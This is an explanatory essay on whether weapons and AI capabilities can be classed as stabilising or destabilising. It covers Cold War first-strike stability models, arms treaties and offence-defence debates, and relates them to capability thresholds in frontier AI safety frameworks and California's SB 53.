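# Whether AI capabilities can be classed as stabilising or destabilising, and what this means for frontier capability thresholds

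## Strategic stability and capability thresholds: the basic ideas

Arms control is the effort of rival states to limit their weapons, by agreement or by restraint. Since the late 1950s, arms control specialists have called nuclear weapons stabilising if they make war between nuclear powers less likely, and destabilising if they make it more likely. Companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now classify capabilities in a similar way. They publish policies that name certain abilities, such as giving clear instructions for making a deadly pathogen, and promise stronger safeguards once a model has them. But the same missile or model can serve very different ends, which raises the question of whether a capability can be labelled this way at all. Strategists have argued about this for decades, and AI developers and legislators now face the same question.

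### Two rivals in a crisis

A nuclear force can threaten the enemy's cities or attack the enemy's nuclear weapons before they are launched. Strategists call the second approach counterforce. In books published in 1946, Bernard Brodie and William Borden disagreed about which would matter more, according to the opening history in Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), a US Army War College essay collection. Brodie saw the atomic bomb as a threat to cities and thought the ability to retaliate in kind would prevent war. Borden expected the two sides to attack each other's air bases, in a contest that a well-planned surprise attack could decide.

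Brodie's answer works only if the bombs survive. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack, and in the early 1950s the United States had less of it than one would expect from the size of its arsenal. Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND Corporation analyst studying bomber bases for the Air Force, calculated that 120 bombs of 40 kilotons each could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the B-47 bombers that the US planned to move overseas before a war. The whole Soviet stockpile in 1953 was also 120 weapons, compared with 1,169 for the United States. This nearly tenfold lead gave the bombers little protection because they stood close together beside their fuel tanks.

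An invented example shows why this matters in a crisis. North and South each have 100 bombers on a few airfields. A raid by 20 bombers can destroy 90 of the other side's aircraft on the ground, and each remaining bomber can destroy one city. During a border dispute, North's leader wonders whether South is about to attack. If North strikes first, South has 10 bombers left and North loses 10 cities. If South strikes first, it uses 20 bombers on the airfields and has 80 left, so North loses 80 cities. North's expected loss from waiting is therefore 80 cities multiplied by the probability *p* that South attacks, which equals the 10 it would lose by striking first when *p* is 10/80, or one in eight. If North's leader counts only North's own losses, attacking is the better choice once *p* seems higher than that, even if North never wanted a war. South's leader can make the same calculation, and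 each knows that the other can, which pushes *p* up further.

If each side instead has 100 missiles on submarines that the other cannot find, and each missile can again destroy one city, a first strike by North destroys none of South's missiles. South then retaliates with all 100, and North is certain to lose 100 cities. If North waits, it loses those cities only if South attacks. Striking first is therefore worse for North unless South is certain to attack. The same is true for South, so both leaders can wait to see whether the alarm is false.

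The two cases differ in first-strike stability, which depends on whether either side would gain by attacking first in a crisis. Brodie and Wohlstetter both compared the unstable case to a gunfight in a Western, and the economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of "good" and "bad" weapons on the same reasoning. Glenn Kent and David Thaler emphasise perception. In their definition, which Elbridge Colby quotes in his chapter of the volume, the situation is stable when neither leader sees an advantage in striking first to avoid the worse outcome of striking second.

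Cold War analysts ran far larger versions of the North–South calculation. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar who also writes in Colby and Gerson, grants that these models had some value, but they covered only part of the problem. It is easier to put silo hardness and missile accuracy into an equation than panic, bad advice or a misread message. Acton therefore considers first-strike stability necessary but not sufficient for a stable crisis.

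The same fear can also drive a slower build-up of weapons. Suppose the border quarrel ends, but North worries about the next one and buys another 100 bombers. South could now face a bigger raid, so it buys more too. Arms-race stability concerns whether one side's deployments push the other to build more. Acton treats the two parts of stability as one phenomenon at different speeds. A state that fears a first strike can fire within minutes, raise its alert level within days, move existing weapons within months or build new ones over years. In August 1978 the United States dispersed aircraft from five bomber bases after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to its East Coast. Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly out of fear for the survival of the Soviet Union's small long-range force.

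### A term without an agreed definition

Together the two parts make up the narrow definition of strategic stability, in which states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up their nuclear forces. McDowell uses this definition as his baseline in *Stability by Any Other Name*, a chapter for the PIR Center, a Russian institute that studies nuclear policy. He credits it to Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary in the New START arms treaty talks. Warner observed that people use the phrase in at least three ways. Some mean the narrow sense, some mean the absence of armed conflict between nuclear states, and some, more loosely still, mean a region or a world in which states live in harmony.

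Scholars also disagree about the narrow sense. Acton counts an incentive to strike or build up only if it comes from fear that the other side might use nuclear weapons first. Colby thinks first-strike stability alone is not enough. He argues that if nobody would ever use nuclear weapons first, an aggressor would have less to fear from starting a conventional war, so his definition allows for nuclear use in defence of vital interests in extreme circumstances. Trinkunas and Lin, in their *Introduction* (2026) to a set of essays on emerging technologies, describe strategic stability as a state in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use during a conflict. Their definition does not mention build-ups. These differences can change how one classes a weapon. A small warhead for limited first use on behalf of an ally might be consistent with stability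 on Colby's definition, but it looks suspect on the narrow one.

Governments are vaguer still. Acton counted 49 uses of "stable", "stability" and "instability" in the main text of the 2010 US Nuclear Posture Review, which does not define them. Russia's Military Doctrine of the same year puts attempts to destabilise individual states and attempts to undermine strategic stability in a single item on its list of dangers. McDowell thinks this probably refers to the "colour revolutions", the uprisings in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan between 2003 and 2005. In May 2025 Russia and China issued a joint statement on strategic stability, circulated in Geneva as the Conference on Disarmament's *Note Verbale dated 15 May 2025* (2025). The two governments call the growth of military alliances near other nuclear powers' borders "highly destabilizing", object in similar terms to the American "Golden Dome"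 missile defence plan, and say that AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, undermines strategic stability.

Missile defence shows the problems that this vagueness can cause. The Obama administration presented it in 2010 as a way to reassure allies while the US relied less on nuclear weapons. Russian officials feared that interceptors could one day stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike. McDowell concludes that an American attempt to strengthen stability had the opposite effect, because it relied on systems that Russia regarded as intensely destabilising and so encouraged Russia to build weapons that could evade them. It is even harder to judge whether an alliance is destabilising, because an alliance has no technical features that would settle the question. Of the available definitions, the narrow one comes closest to something that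 an analyst could check against the properties of a weapon.

### Frontier models, frameworks and thresholds

A frontier AI model is, loosely, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, has a more exact definition. According to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the Act covers a model if it has general outputs, adapts to a wide range of tasks, and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train on a broad data set. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The amount of computing is a proxy for ability, because models trained with more computing have so far tended to be more capable. The legislature also found that models behind the frontier may come to pose catastrophic risk, according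 to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025).

A frontier AI safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with such a policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the South Korean company Naver. Developers wrote the first of these documents voluntarily, but California's SB 53 now requires them from the companies it covers. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that a framework under the Act must cover how the company identifies, assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks, how it governs its internal use of frontier models, and how it secures unreleased model weights, the numbers that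 make up a trained model and that a thief could copy.

Frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model capability, stated in advance, that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. The example of pathogen instructions mentioned at the start comes from *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. Stating the level early is useful because safeguards against biological or cyber misuse can take a lot of money and time to prepare, and because a company that waits until it has a finished model will tend to decide case by case.

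The Frontier Model Forum compares several ways to define thresholds. Most developers have chosen capability as a compromise, since it is easier to measure than risk and more closely tied to harm than training compute. Compute is easy to measure, but a compute threshold includes large models that are harmless and misses small ones that are dangerous. A threshold based on risk itself, stated as the probability and severity of harm, would be the most direct. Aviation regulators use this approach when they set an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they have long records of failures to work from, which AI developers lack. Some developers instead start from an outcome they want to prevent and ask whether a model could uniquely enable a scenario that leads to it.

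The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the compromise has a drawback, because capability is an indirect proxy for risk, and a threshold based on capability alone may miss how people use a system after its release. Much of the difficulty arises because AI models are dual-use, meaning that they can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, or both civilian and military ones. A model can find the same software flaws for an engineer who wants to repair them and a criminal who wants to exploit them, and the two uses differ only once someone acts on the results.

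### Rules about what a thing can do

Missile agreements and AI safety frameworks can both attach rules to what a thing can do before anyone knows how its owner will use it. In June 1990, the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990) set out the two governments' aims for their next arms talks. The governments agreed to emphasise removing incentives for a first strike by putting fewer warheads on each missile and giving priority to weapons likely to survive an attack. One can apply that rule without knowing what either side intends. A capability threshold works in much the same way. A model that crosses it gets the stronger safeguards whether its eventual users are vaccine researchers or terrorists.

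The parallel is limited. "Destabilising" describes a relation between rivals, so the same missile may matter a great deal to one pair of states and hardly at all to another. A capability threshold concerns danger to the public, and developers usually apply it to their own products. The 1990 statement provides for on-site inspection, and inspectors can count warheads, but the Frontier Model Forum still lists how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold as an open question.

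Whether rules of this kind can work depends on three questions that evidence can bear on:

- **Does the capability fix the effect?** If it does, anyone who knows what a weapon or a model can do also knows which way it will push. Trinkunas and Lin give some reason for doubt. AI that sifts sensor data might help a state to find its rival's mobile missile launchers, and it might also help leaders in a crisis to tell a real warning from noise. They still expect the bad effects to dominate in the short to medium term.
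- **Can the capability be measured?** A rule is of little use if nobody can tell which side of the line a model is on.
- **Does a line last once drawn?** Technology moves, and whoever drew the line may later have good or bad reasons to shift it.

A rule can fail on any one of these and pass the others. For example, compute is easy to count, but a compute threshold can become outdated as developers learn to get the same capabilities from less compute.

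There are roughly four positions on what restrictions should depend on. Some strategists hold that a weapon's technical properties determine whether it is stabilising, so the rules should follow those properties. Their critics argue that this depends on the owner's aims and plans, and that the same hardware can stabilise or destabilise. Most frontier AI developers with a safety framework set thresholds at measured levels of model capability, because they think some abilities call for stronger safeguards whoever uses them. Others would regulate what people may do with a model, for what purpose, and who may have access to it.

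## The case that technical properties decide a weapon's effect

The best-known version of the technical position comes from Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be content for the burglar to leave. But either may shoot because he fears that the other is about to, or that the other fears the same of him. The danger comes from the advantage of shooting first, as it did for North and South.

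Applying this reasoning to nuclear weapons, Schelling concluded, against ordinary moral instinct, that a weapon that can only kill people and cannot damage the enemy's striking force is "profoundly defensive", because it gives its owner no reason to strike first, whereas a weapon that can find and destroy missiles and bombers does. In an essay of the same year, *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960), he likened a standoff between two retaliatory forces to an exchange of hostages.

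Schelling's pure "strike-back" weapon is an inaccurate missile with a very dirty bomb, so well hidden or protected that the enemy cannot destroy it. Its owner loses nothing by waiting. His pure "strike-first" weapon is either too exposed to survive an attack or so specialised in destroying enemy weapons on the ground that it is nearly useless once those weapons have been launched. He conceded that most weapons fall between these extremes. If states gave up every weapon with any value in a first strike, they might not have enough left to threaten retaliation. He therefore wanted negotiators to begin with the clearest cases, such as bombers and missiles that stood unprotected within the other side's reach.

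### How much suspicion a balance can bear

Schelling's ninth chapter uses a small game to answer a possible objection, that a peaceful state will not attack, whatever weapons it owns. In the game, peace has a value of 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack has a value of *h*, and suffering one has a value of −*h*. If both attack at once, each gets 0. *P* is the chance that the other side attacks without good reason, through error or irrationality.

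A leader who waits can expect (1 − *P*) − *Ph*, and one who attacks can expect (1 − *P*)*h*, so waiting is better as long as *P* is less than 1 − *h*. If *h* is 0.5, waiting is better as long as the leader thinks the chance that the rival will attack is below 50%. If *h* is 0.9, attacking is better once the leader puts that chance above 10%.

Weapons affect the limit on tolerable suspicion by changing the chance that a surprise attack works. If that chance is *Q*, the limit becomes 1 − *Qh*. Hiding missiles or putting them in stronger silos lowers *Q*, so each side can be more suspicious of the other without having a reason to strike. Schelling concluded that a state may gain by reducing its own ability to achieve surprise, or even by paying for a better alert system for the enemy. He compared this to a business partner who buys the other a padlock for their shared vault because neither will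 trade until both have one.

This is the strongest reason to think that hardware matters independently of aims. The game includes bad intentions and mistakes in *P*, but the vulnerability of the weapons determines how large *P* can get before an otherwise peaceful state prefers war.

Surprisingly, fear in the game does not feed on itself below the limit, because each side can see that the other has no reason to strike. Above the limit, both attack. Schelling could produce the gradual spiral of the burglar story only by adding another factor, such as nerves or a fallible warning system. A state that thinks an attack is more likely will usually set its warning system to react to weaker evidence. That causes more false alarms, which give the rival more reason to fear an attack.

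### One warhead or ten

A technical detail such as the number of warheads on each missile can create an advantage in striking first. Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles in silos, and one warhead destroys a silo with probability 0.8. The figures below are averages.

| Warheads per missile | Missiles the attacker fires | Missiles destroyed in silos | Attacker's warheads left | Victim's warheads left |
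|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 50 | 80 | 100 | 40 |
| 10 | 20 | 96 | 800 | 40 |

Suppose two sides each have 100 missiles in silos, and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires all 100 destroys 80 on average and has none left against the remaining 20. A smaller attack also leaves the attacker with fewer missiles than the defender, since firing 50 destroys 40 and leaves 50 against 60. With ten warheads per missile, the attacker can aim two warheads at every silo by firing only 20 missiles. Each silo has a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) of surviving both, so the attack destroys 96 missiles on average. The attacker still has 80 missiles with 800 warheads, against four missiles with 40 warheads.

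To find how many enemy missiles one missile destroys on average when its warheads go to separate silos, multiply its number of warheads by the kill probability. The calculation doesn't depend on the character of either government. If the kill probability is 0.8, a one-warhead missile destroys less than one enemy missile, so an attacker uses up its force faster than it destroys the victim's. A two-warhead missile destroys 1.6, so the attacker destroys the victim's force faster than it uses up its own.

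Schelling's missile arithmetic, from before multiple warheads were in service, suggests that larger arsenals can be safer. He supposed that a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter attack and that each incoming missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country has 200 missiles, an enemy needs just over 200 to reduce the survivors below 100. If it has 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. A rival who wants to launch a disarming strike therefore needs an ever larger lead in missiles, which is hard to build in secret.

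That result would not hold if each missile carried ten warheads. An enemy could then deliver 2,400 warheads with 240 missiles, fewer than a third of the number it was attacking. So a limit on the number of missiles can increase or reduce stability, depending on how many warheads each missile carries.

### An index of first-strike stability

Analysts at the RAND Corporation turned this reasoning into a method for comparing whole arsenals. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) compares how badly a country would fare if it struck first with how badly it might fare if it waited and risked an enemy first strike. Kent and Thaler then developed the method for offensive forces in *First-Strike Stability* and extended it to missile defences a year later.

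*Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces* (Canavan, 1997), a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, sets out a version of the calculation in full, using a method for combining costs from a 1986 RAND report by Kent and DeValk. The attacker divides its warheads between the enemy's missiles and other valuable targets. Let *F* be the number it sends at those other targets, and *S* the number the victim can send back. The damage from *F* warheads is 1 − e^(−*kF*), where *k* is about one divided by the number of valuable targets. Damage rises quickly at first, then levels off as the best targets are destroyed.

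Each side cares about the damage it suffers and, to a degree set by the weight *L*, about the damage that it fails to inflict. The two costs are:

- cost of striking first, *C₁* = (1 − e^(−*kS*) + *L*e^(−*kF*)) / (1 + *L*)
- cost of striking second, *C₂* = (1 − e^(−*kF*) + *L*e^(−*kS*)) / (1 + *L*)

The index for one side is *C₁*/*C₂*. A value near 1 means the side gains almost nothing by going first, and a value near 0 means it gains a great deal. *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements* (Canavan, 2001) multiplies the two sides' ratios to get a single figure for the pair.

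These formulas can be applied to the missile example with 1,000 valuable targets on each side and *L* at 0.6, settings from Canavan's later paper. With one warhead per missile, the cost is 0.39 for striking first and 0.37 for striking second, a ratio of 1.05, so attacking is slightly worse than being attacked. With two warheads, the ratio is 0.87. With ten, it is 0.27, because the cost is 0.19 for striking first and 0.70 for striking second. For two identical forces with ten warheads per missile, the combined index is about 0.07.

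*L* has little effect here, even though it describes how much a leader wants to hurt the enemy rather than a technical property of the weapon. If *L* falls to 0.3, the ten-warhead ratio becomes 0.21, and if it rises to 1, the ratio becomes 0.32. The one-warhead ratio stays above 1 in both cases, so leaders with quite different degrees of aggression would rank the two kinds of missile in the same order. Canavan likewise found that, with 1,000 three-warhead missiles on each side, the index stayed near 0.6 across a wide range of *L*.

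His other results mostly support the sorting too. Stability rose as he reduced either the number of warheads per missile or the probability that each would destroy its target. But at about 100 missiles a side, forces with three warheads per missile scored almost as well on stability as forces with one, because an attacker with so few warheads did best to aim more of them at targets other than the enemy's missiles. How much multiple warheads reduce stability therefore depends on the size of the force as well as its design.

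Kent and colleagues concluded in 1988 that the American and Soviet forces of the time were not unduly unstable. Their more lasting finding was that the types of weapon and how they were based mattered more than total numbers. Cuts alone would do little for stability and could reduce it. They recommended combining reductions with better basing, which fits the table above. For example, a treaty that halved the number of silos but let the remaining missiles carry more warheads could leave both sides more tempted to strike.

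War can be unlikely even when the index is poor. In his 2001 paper, Canavan let chance decide which side could strike first. In one case with equal forces, striking first scored 0.33, doing nothing 0.38 and being struck first 0.74, where lower is better. A leader who was sure of going first would therefore attack. But starting a confrontation also risks being struck first, so on these figures it is worthwhile only if the chance of going first is above 88 percent. An incentive to strike can therefore exist for years without anyone acting on it, and the case against such weapons is that they make a crisis more dangerous when one comes.

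### Which weapons fall where

Submarine-launched missiles are the clearest case of a stabilising weapon because, as in the example of North and South, their owner can safely wait. Schelling wanted both sides to have enough missile submarines like the American Polaris boats. He accepted that the US Navy had to look for ways to detect submarines, if only to learn how to hide its own, but thought Americans should perhaps hope that none existed. If the Soviet Union knew its submarines were safe, it would have one less reason to strike first. The early missiles' poor accuracy was also stabilising because it made them bad at destroying silos.

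Land-based missiles with several warheads are the clearest example of a destabilising weapon. They are efficient at attacking silos and are also tempting targets. In the ten-warhead example, an attacker who uses two warheads has a 96 percent chance of destroying ten. The owner of such missiles therefore has to worry that it will lose most of its force if it delays at all in a crisis.

Missile defence can also be destabilising, though less obviously, because it can help a country that strikes first far more than one that waits. Suppose a defence can stop 40 warheads. If the victim in the example had it, 760 of the attacker's remaining 800 warheads would still get through. If the attacker had it, it could stop all 40 warheads that the victim could fire back after losing most of its missiles.

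Using a fuller method, Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, similarly found that nationwide missile defence by either superpower, in competition with the other's offensive forces, generally reduced first-strike stability. They thought a defence able to handle only an accidental launch or an attack by a third country might be harmless, but the first phase of the planned American system seemed to exceed that level. They also considered effective bomber forces critical to any move towards a defence-dominated world, presumably because defences against ballistic missiles do not stop aircraft.

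A defence's effect also depends on what it protects. Schelling pointed out that an even chance of saving Chicago from a large bomb is discouraging, whereas a defence that saves a large part of the retaliatory force may deter the attack altogether. Interceptors around missile silos can therefore be stabilising even though the same interceptors around cities are not.

Civil defence, such as fallout shelters, falls in the same class as the defence of cities. If shelters can protect a population against a weakened retaliation but not against a full first strike, they too favour the side that strikes first. In Schelling's terms, shelters take back some of the hostages. He added that civil defence policy also had to address dangers that his analysis of surprise attack left out, including limited wars and attacks by third parties.

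Both kinds of defence also risk an arms race. According to Kent's memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, he spent most of a year studying ways to limit damage from a nuclear attack, from interceptors to shelters. He concluded that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such defence with a larger attack, and that this would cost less than the defence had cost the United States. A defence that is cheaper to defeat than to build gives the rival a strong reason to add warheads. Critics object that the owner's plans can change any entry on the list, but readers can at least check the reason given for each one.

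### From the typology to treaties

The two superpowers wrote parts of this list into their agreements. On 26 May 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which banned nationwide missile defences and allowed each country two small sites, later reduced to one. The treaty does not use the term "strategic stability", but in its preamble, which *Russia in Global Affairs* quotes, the governments gave both of the theory's reasons for limiting defences. They expected the limits to help curb the race in offensive weapons and to lower the risk of nuclear war.

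The joint statement of June 1990 went further by applying the same logic to offensive weapons. It called for fewer warheads per missile and more survivable forces, which is close to what the index found. The statement's practical value depended on the talks that followed.

Those talks produced START II, which George H.W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed in January 1993. It would have banned land-based intercontinental missiles with more than one warhead while letting submarine missiles keep several. This followed the theory closely, since the negotiators treated multiple warheads as dangerous in a fixed silo that an enemy could target but tolerable in a submarine it could not find.

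None of these arrangements now works as a limit. START II never entered into force. Russia ratified it in 2000 on condition that the United States approve several 1997 agreements, including one that separated permitted missile defences from banned ones, but the United States did not. The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect on 13 June 2002, and Russia declared the next day that it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

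The technical sorting can explain this outcome fairly well. If the United States was free to build defences, Russia had more reason to keep heavy missiles with many warheads, which are a cheap way to overwhelm interceptors. The stabilising rules depended on one another, so removing the limit on defence weakened the case for the limit on warheads. Russia went on to deploy new land missiles with multiple warheads. The United States chose to put a single warhead on each of its land missiles anyway. The 2010 Nuclear Posture Review justified this choice as a way to reduce "the incentives for either side to strike first" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2013).

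*Russia in Global Affairs* gives another explanation, which is harder to fit into the theory. In the 1990s Washington no longer saw Russia as an enemy comparable to the Soviet Union, and Russia's economy was too weak for a build-up to seem likely. Arms control lost much of its purpose, although both countries still had the weapons that had worried them before. This suggests that technical properties matter most when two states already see each other as likely enemies. In Schelling's game, too, even quite vulnerable forces may give neither side a reason to attack if *P* is close to zero.

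### Known targets, known odds and similar leaders

The calculations assume that an attacker knows where the targets are. Suppose the victim in the ten-warhead example moves its 100 missiles among 500 identical silos. The attacker now needs all 1,000 of its warheads to aim two at each silo, which leaves it with none while the victim still has 40. The missile has the same accuracy and number of warheads as before, but it has lost most of its usefulness for a first strike.

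Knowing the temporary condition of an enemy's forces can matter as much as knowing their location. Schelling mentions that hurricane winds once disabled a very large part of the American B-36 bomber force. An enemy who knew this on the day would have been far more dangerous than one who knew only that such things happen. Schelling therefore worried that inspections meant to prevent surprise attack could make weapons easier to destroy.

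The kill probability also depends on the strength of the target silo. Leitenberg (2026), in a paper originally written while the Soviet Union existed, compares silos built to withstand pressures of 300 and 2,000 pounds per square inch. An American missile of moderate accuracy and yield might threaten the weaker silo but would probably be unable to destroy the stronger one. If stronger silos cut the kill probability in the ten-warhead example from 0.8 to 0.1, an attacker that fired all 1,000 warheads, ten at each silo, would destroy about 65 missiles. The attacker would then have no warheads left, while the victim would still have about 350.

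This is consistent with the technical position, because the hardness of a silo is also a technical property. But it means the classification has to cover a pair of opposing forces rather than a missile by itself, as it did when the analysts who used the index entered both arsenals in the calculation. A treaty that names a single type of weapon is a shortcut that works only while the other side's forces stay roughly as the negotiators expected.

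The last assumption concerns how leaders count losses. With 1,000 valuable targets, 40 retaliating warheads count as only 4 percent damage, but a president might see the loss of 40 cities as the end of the country. Replacing 1,000 with 10 in the formula, so that a handful of explosions means near-total ruin, raises the ten-warhead ratio from 0.27 to 0.97. This removes almost all of the advantage in striking first, although the missiles are identical. The index is much more sensitive to this judgement than to *L*, and inspectors cannot check a leader's judgement the way they can count warheads.

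Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, doubted that leaders would reason from expected costs at all. He wrote plausible stories of how a first strike might happen and compared them with research on human error. Most of the routes he found involved desperation and fatalism, such as a belief that total war was inevitable and that the enemy was about to start it. He expected people in that state to fixate on the worst case or grasp at the best one. He complained that analysts tended to call the systems they liked stabilising and those they disliked destabilising, without meaning anything concrete. Davis still recommended more survivable forces and command systems, but he thought analysts gave the vulnerability of weapons too much prominence compared with leaders' fears and perceptions.

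## The case that aims and plans decide, not hardware

Davis's complaint that analysts call the systems they like stabilising also applies to governments. In 1932 they tried to classify the world's weapons at the League of Nations' disarmament conference in Geneva. On 22 April the conference's General Commission adopted two resolutions on "qualitative disarmament", which meant banning certain kinds of weapon or putting them under international control, rather than limiting how many a state could own. It approved the principle in the first resolution, and in the second it asked expert commissions on land, sea and air forces to identify the weapons to which the principle should apply. The League of Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological Weapons* (1932), a committee report from the conference, lists the three tests: weapons that were "most specifically offensive", those most effective against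 national defence, and those most threatening to civilians.

### Battleships, tanks and gas

The naval experts reached deadlock within days. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, had proposed qualitative disarmament, but on 25 April a British admiral told the naval commission that the proposal did not apply to the sea. Britain, the United States and Japan, which had the three largest navies, insisted that battleships were not offensive, while the other states' experts said they were. Britain argued that its battleships could not attack without the help of other weapons and that it needed them for defence. France then used the same argument to defend its tanks.

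The British were willing to call tanks of about 25 tons and above offensive, but they wanted to keep those of about 20 tons and below, partly for police work in the colonies. The complete draft treaty that Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald presented in March 1933 set the limit for tanks at 16 tons, according to Davies (2004), in *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34*. A 20-ton tank was now over the limit, although the tank itself had not changed. The victors of the First World War had also forbidden Germany to have tanks or military aircraft, which made it awkward for them to describe their own as defensive.

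President Herbert Hoover offered a simpler list in June 1932. He wanted to abolish bombers, tanks, heavy guns, and chemical and biological weapons, but only to reduce navies. The navy was the main American force. Davies reports that the German, Soviet and Italian delegations accepted the plan. Simon rejected most of it, including the complete abolition of tanks and of aerial bombing, which Britain wanted to keep for "police" purposes.

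The experts on chemical weapons did agree, mostly by avoiding the question of offence and defence. All fourteen states on the committee accepted that gas threatened civilians, because nobody can control where it drifts. They disagreed about the other two tests, since some members thought gas could be just as useful to a defender, but they dropped the argument because meeting one test was enough. They also concluded that a chemical becomes a weapon only through its use, so they proposed to cover the use of harmful substances to injure an enemy, along with devices built specially for that purpose. They made an exception for incendiary shells designed to shoot down aircraft, if they were used only for that.

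The World Disarmament Conference had bigger problems than how to sort weapons. Germany demanded equal rights, and France would not disarm without security guarantees, which Britain and the United States would not give. Germany left for good in October 1933, and the conference adjourned for the last time in June 1934. A perfect list of offensive weapons would not have settled that quarrel, so the conference's failure does not prove that sorting weapons is impossible. The better lesson is that governments tended to choose categories that spared their own forces.

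### Can offence and defence be told apart?

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the question its modern form in 1978, when he was studying the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. He argued that how bad the dilemma gets depends on the offence-defence balance and on distinguishability. The offence-defence balance is how much easier or cheaper it is to attack than to defend with the means available. Distinguishability is how far an outside observer can tell a defensive force from an offensive one. If defence has the advantage and looks different from offence, states can protect themselves without frightening their neighbours.

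Jervis knew that hardware alone did not settle either point. One of his examples is the naval settlement of 1922, in which Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. The agreement on fortifications made the same American battleships more defensive, because they would have had to cross the ocean without protected bases and were therefore less of a threat to Japan.

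Jervis also knew that experts misjudge the balance between offence and defence. In 1914 both sides expected attackers to win quickly, but trenches and machine guns favoured defenders. After the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, the first analyses suggested that cheap anti-tank missiles had restored the defenders' advantage. Later studies cast doubt on this, and Jervis declined to give a verdict.

Jack Levy objected in 1984 that scholars did not agree on what they were measuring. He found that "offensive advantage" could mean that territory is easy to conquer, that the weapons themselves have an offensive character, that an attacker needs relatively few resources to beat a defender, or that striking first brings an advantage. A weapon can fit one of these meanings and not another. A vulnerable nuclear missile gives its owner a reason to fire first but does not make a neighbour easier to occupy. A reader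 could also reasonably class the hydrogen bomb as either offensive or defensive. Jervis himself thought that defence against nuclear weapons was impossible, yet that their effect was much like that of a world in which defence dominates, because an attacker would be destroyed in turn.

Keir Lieber then tested the theory against the history of railways, modern rifles and artillery, tanks, and nuclear weapons. He found that the common rule of thumb, that better mobility helps the attacker and better firepower helps the defender, was unreliable. Railways let defenders rush in reinforcements, and the German victory over France in 1940 owed more to how the Germans used their tanks than to the tanks themselves. He also found little sign that leaders had gone to war because they thought technology favoured attack.

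In 1998, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann had already proposed a definition that avoids much of this problem. They defined the offence-defence balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If a defender has spent $1 billion and an attacker would need to spend $3 billion to break through, the ratio is 3 and defence has a clear advantage. The ratio applies to a pair of states at a particular time, such as France and Germany, rather than to a weapon such as the tank. It depends on geography and other factors as well as technology.

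This approach answers Levy by using one definition consistently. It also somewhat weakens Lieber's cases, because technology is only one of the inputs. But someone has to analyse a whole military campaign, assuming that both sides will fight competently, before they can say how a new weapon changes the ratio. A separate ratio for each pair of neighbours would have been no use to the delegates in Geneva, who wanted a list of banned weapons that would apply to every state.

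### Rivals who do not think alike

Critics of nuclear typologies go further, because nuclear deterrence depends on what the other side thinks. The clearest statement of the case is in *The Strategic Stability Dialogue* (Payne and Dodge, 2021), a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. Keith Payne is a former Pentagon official.

Payne and Dodge argue that nobody can call a weapon destabilising in advance without knowing how the other side will react to it. American strategists thought they knew, because they assumed that Soviet leaders had much the same aims and fears as themselves. Payne and Dodge call this assumption mirror-imaging. They quote Herbert York, who had run Pentagon research under Eisenhower and Kennedy and told senators in 1970: "We imagine them trying to deter us as we try to deter them." If both governments think that any step towards nuclear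 war is unthinkable, each needs only a secure threat against the other's cities, and missile defences and accurate missiles add only fear.

Payne and Dodge deny that today's rivals think this way. In their view, Russia's leaders treat the threat of limited nuclear first use as a tool for changing borders, and accept risks that American leaders would not. Such a government might seize some territory, fire one small nuclear weapon, and bet that the United States would not reply with an all-out attack, because doing so would bring about America's own destruction. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, about seven months after they wrote, makes their view of Russian risk-taking harder to dismiss.

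Against a government like that, the weapons on the "destabilising" list might prevent a war. A low-yield warhead gives an American president a credible response, and a missile defence makes a small coercive strike less useful. Payne and Dodge conclude that technical characteristics alone cannot determine whether a weapon is stabilising. It also depends on whether the owner wants to preserve the existing order or overturn it, because the same weapon can serve either purpose.

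According to Payne's *Redefining “Stability” for the New Post-Cold War Era* (2021), declared US policy began to depart from the typology in the mid-1970s, when officials described some counterforce weapons as necessary for credible deterrence. By the mid-1980s the United States had openly dropped the idea that its deterrent rested on threatening to destroy Soviet population and industry.

The argument is strongest for limited first use, such as firing a single weapon and waiting to see what happens. Neither Schelling's game of surprise attack nor the index of first-strike stability covers this case, so an analyst who relied on them would miss the danger that worries Payne and Dodge most.

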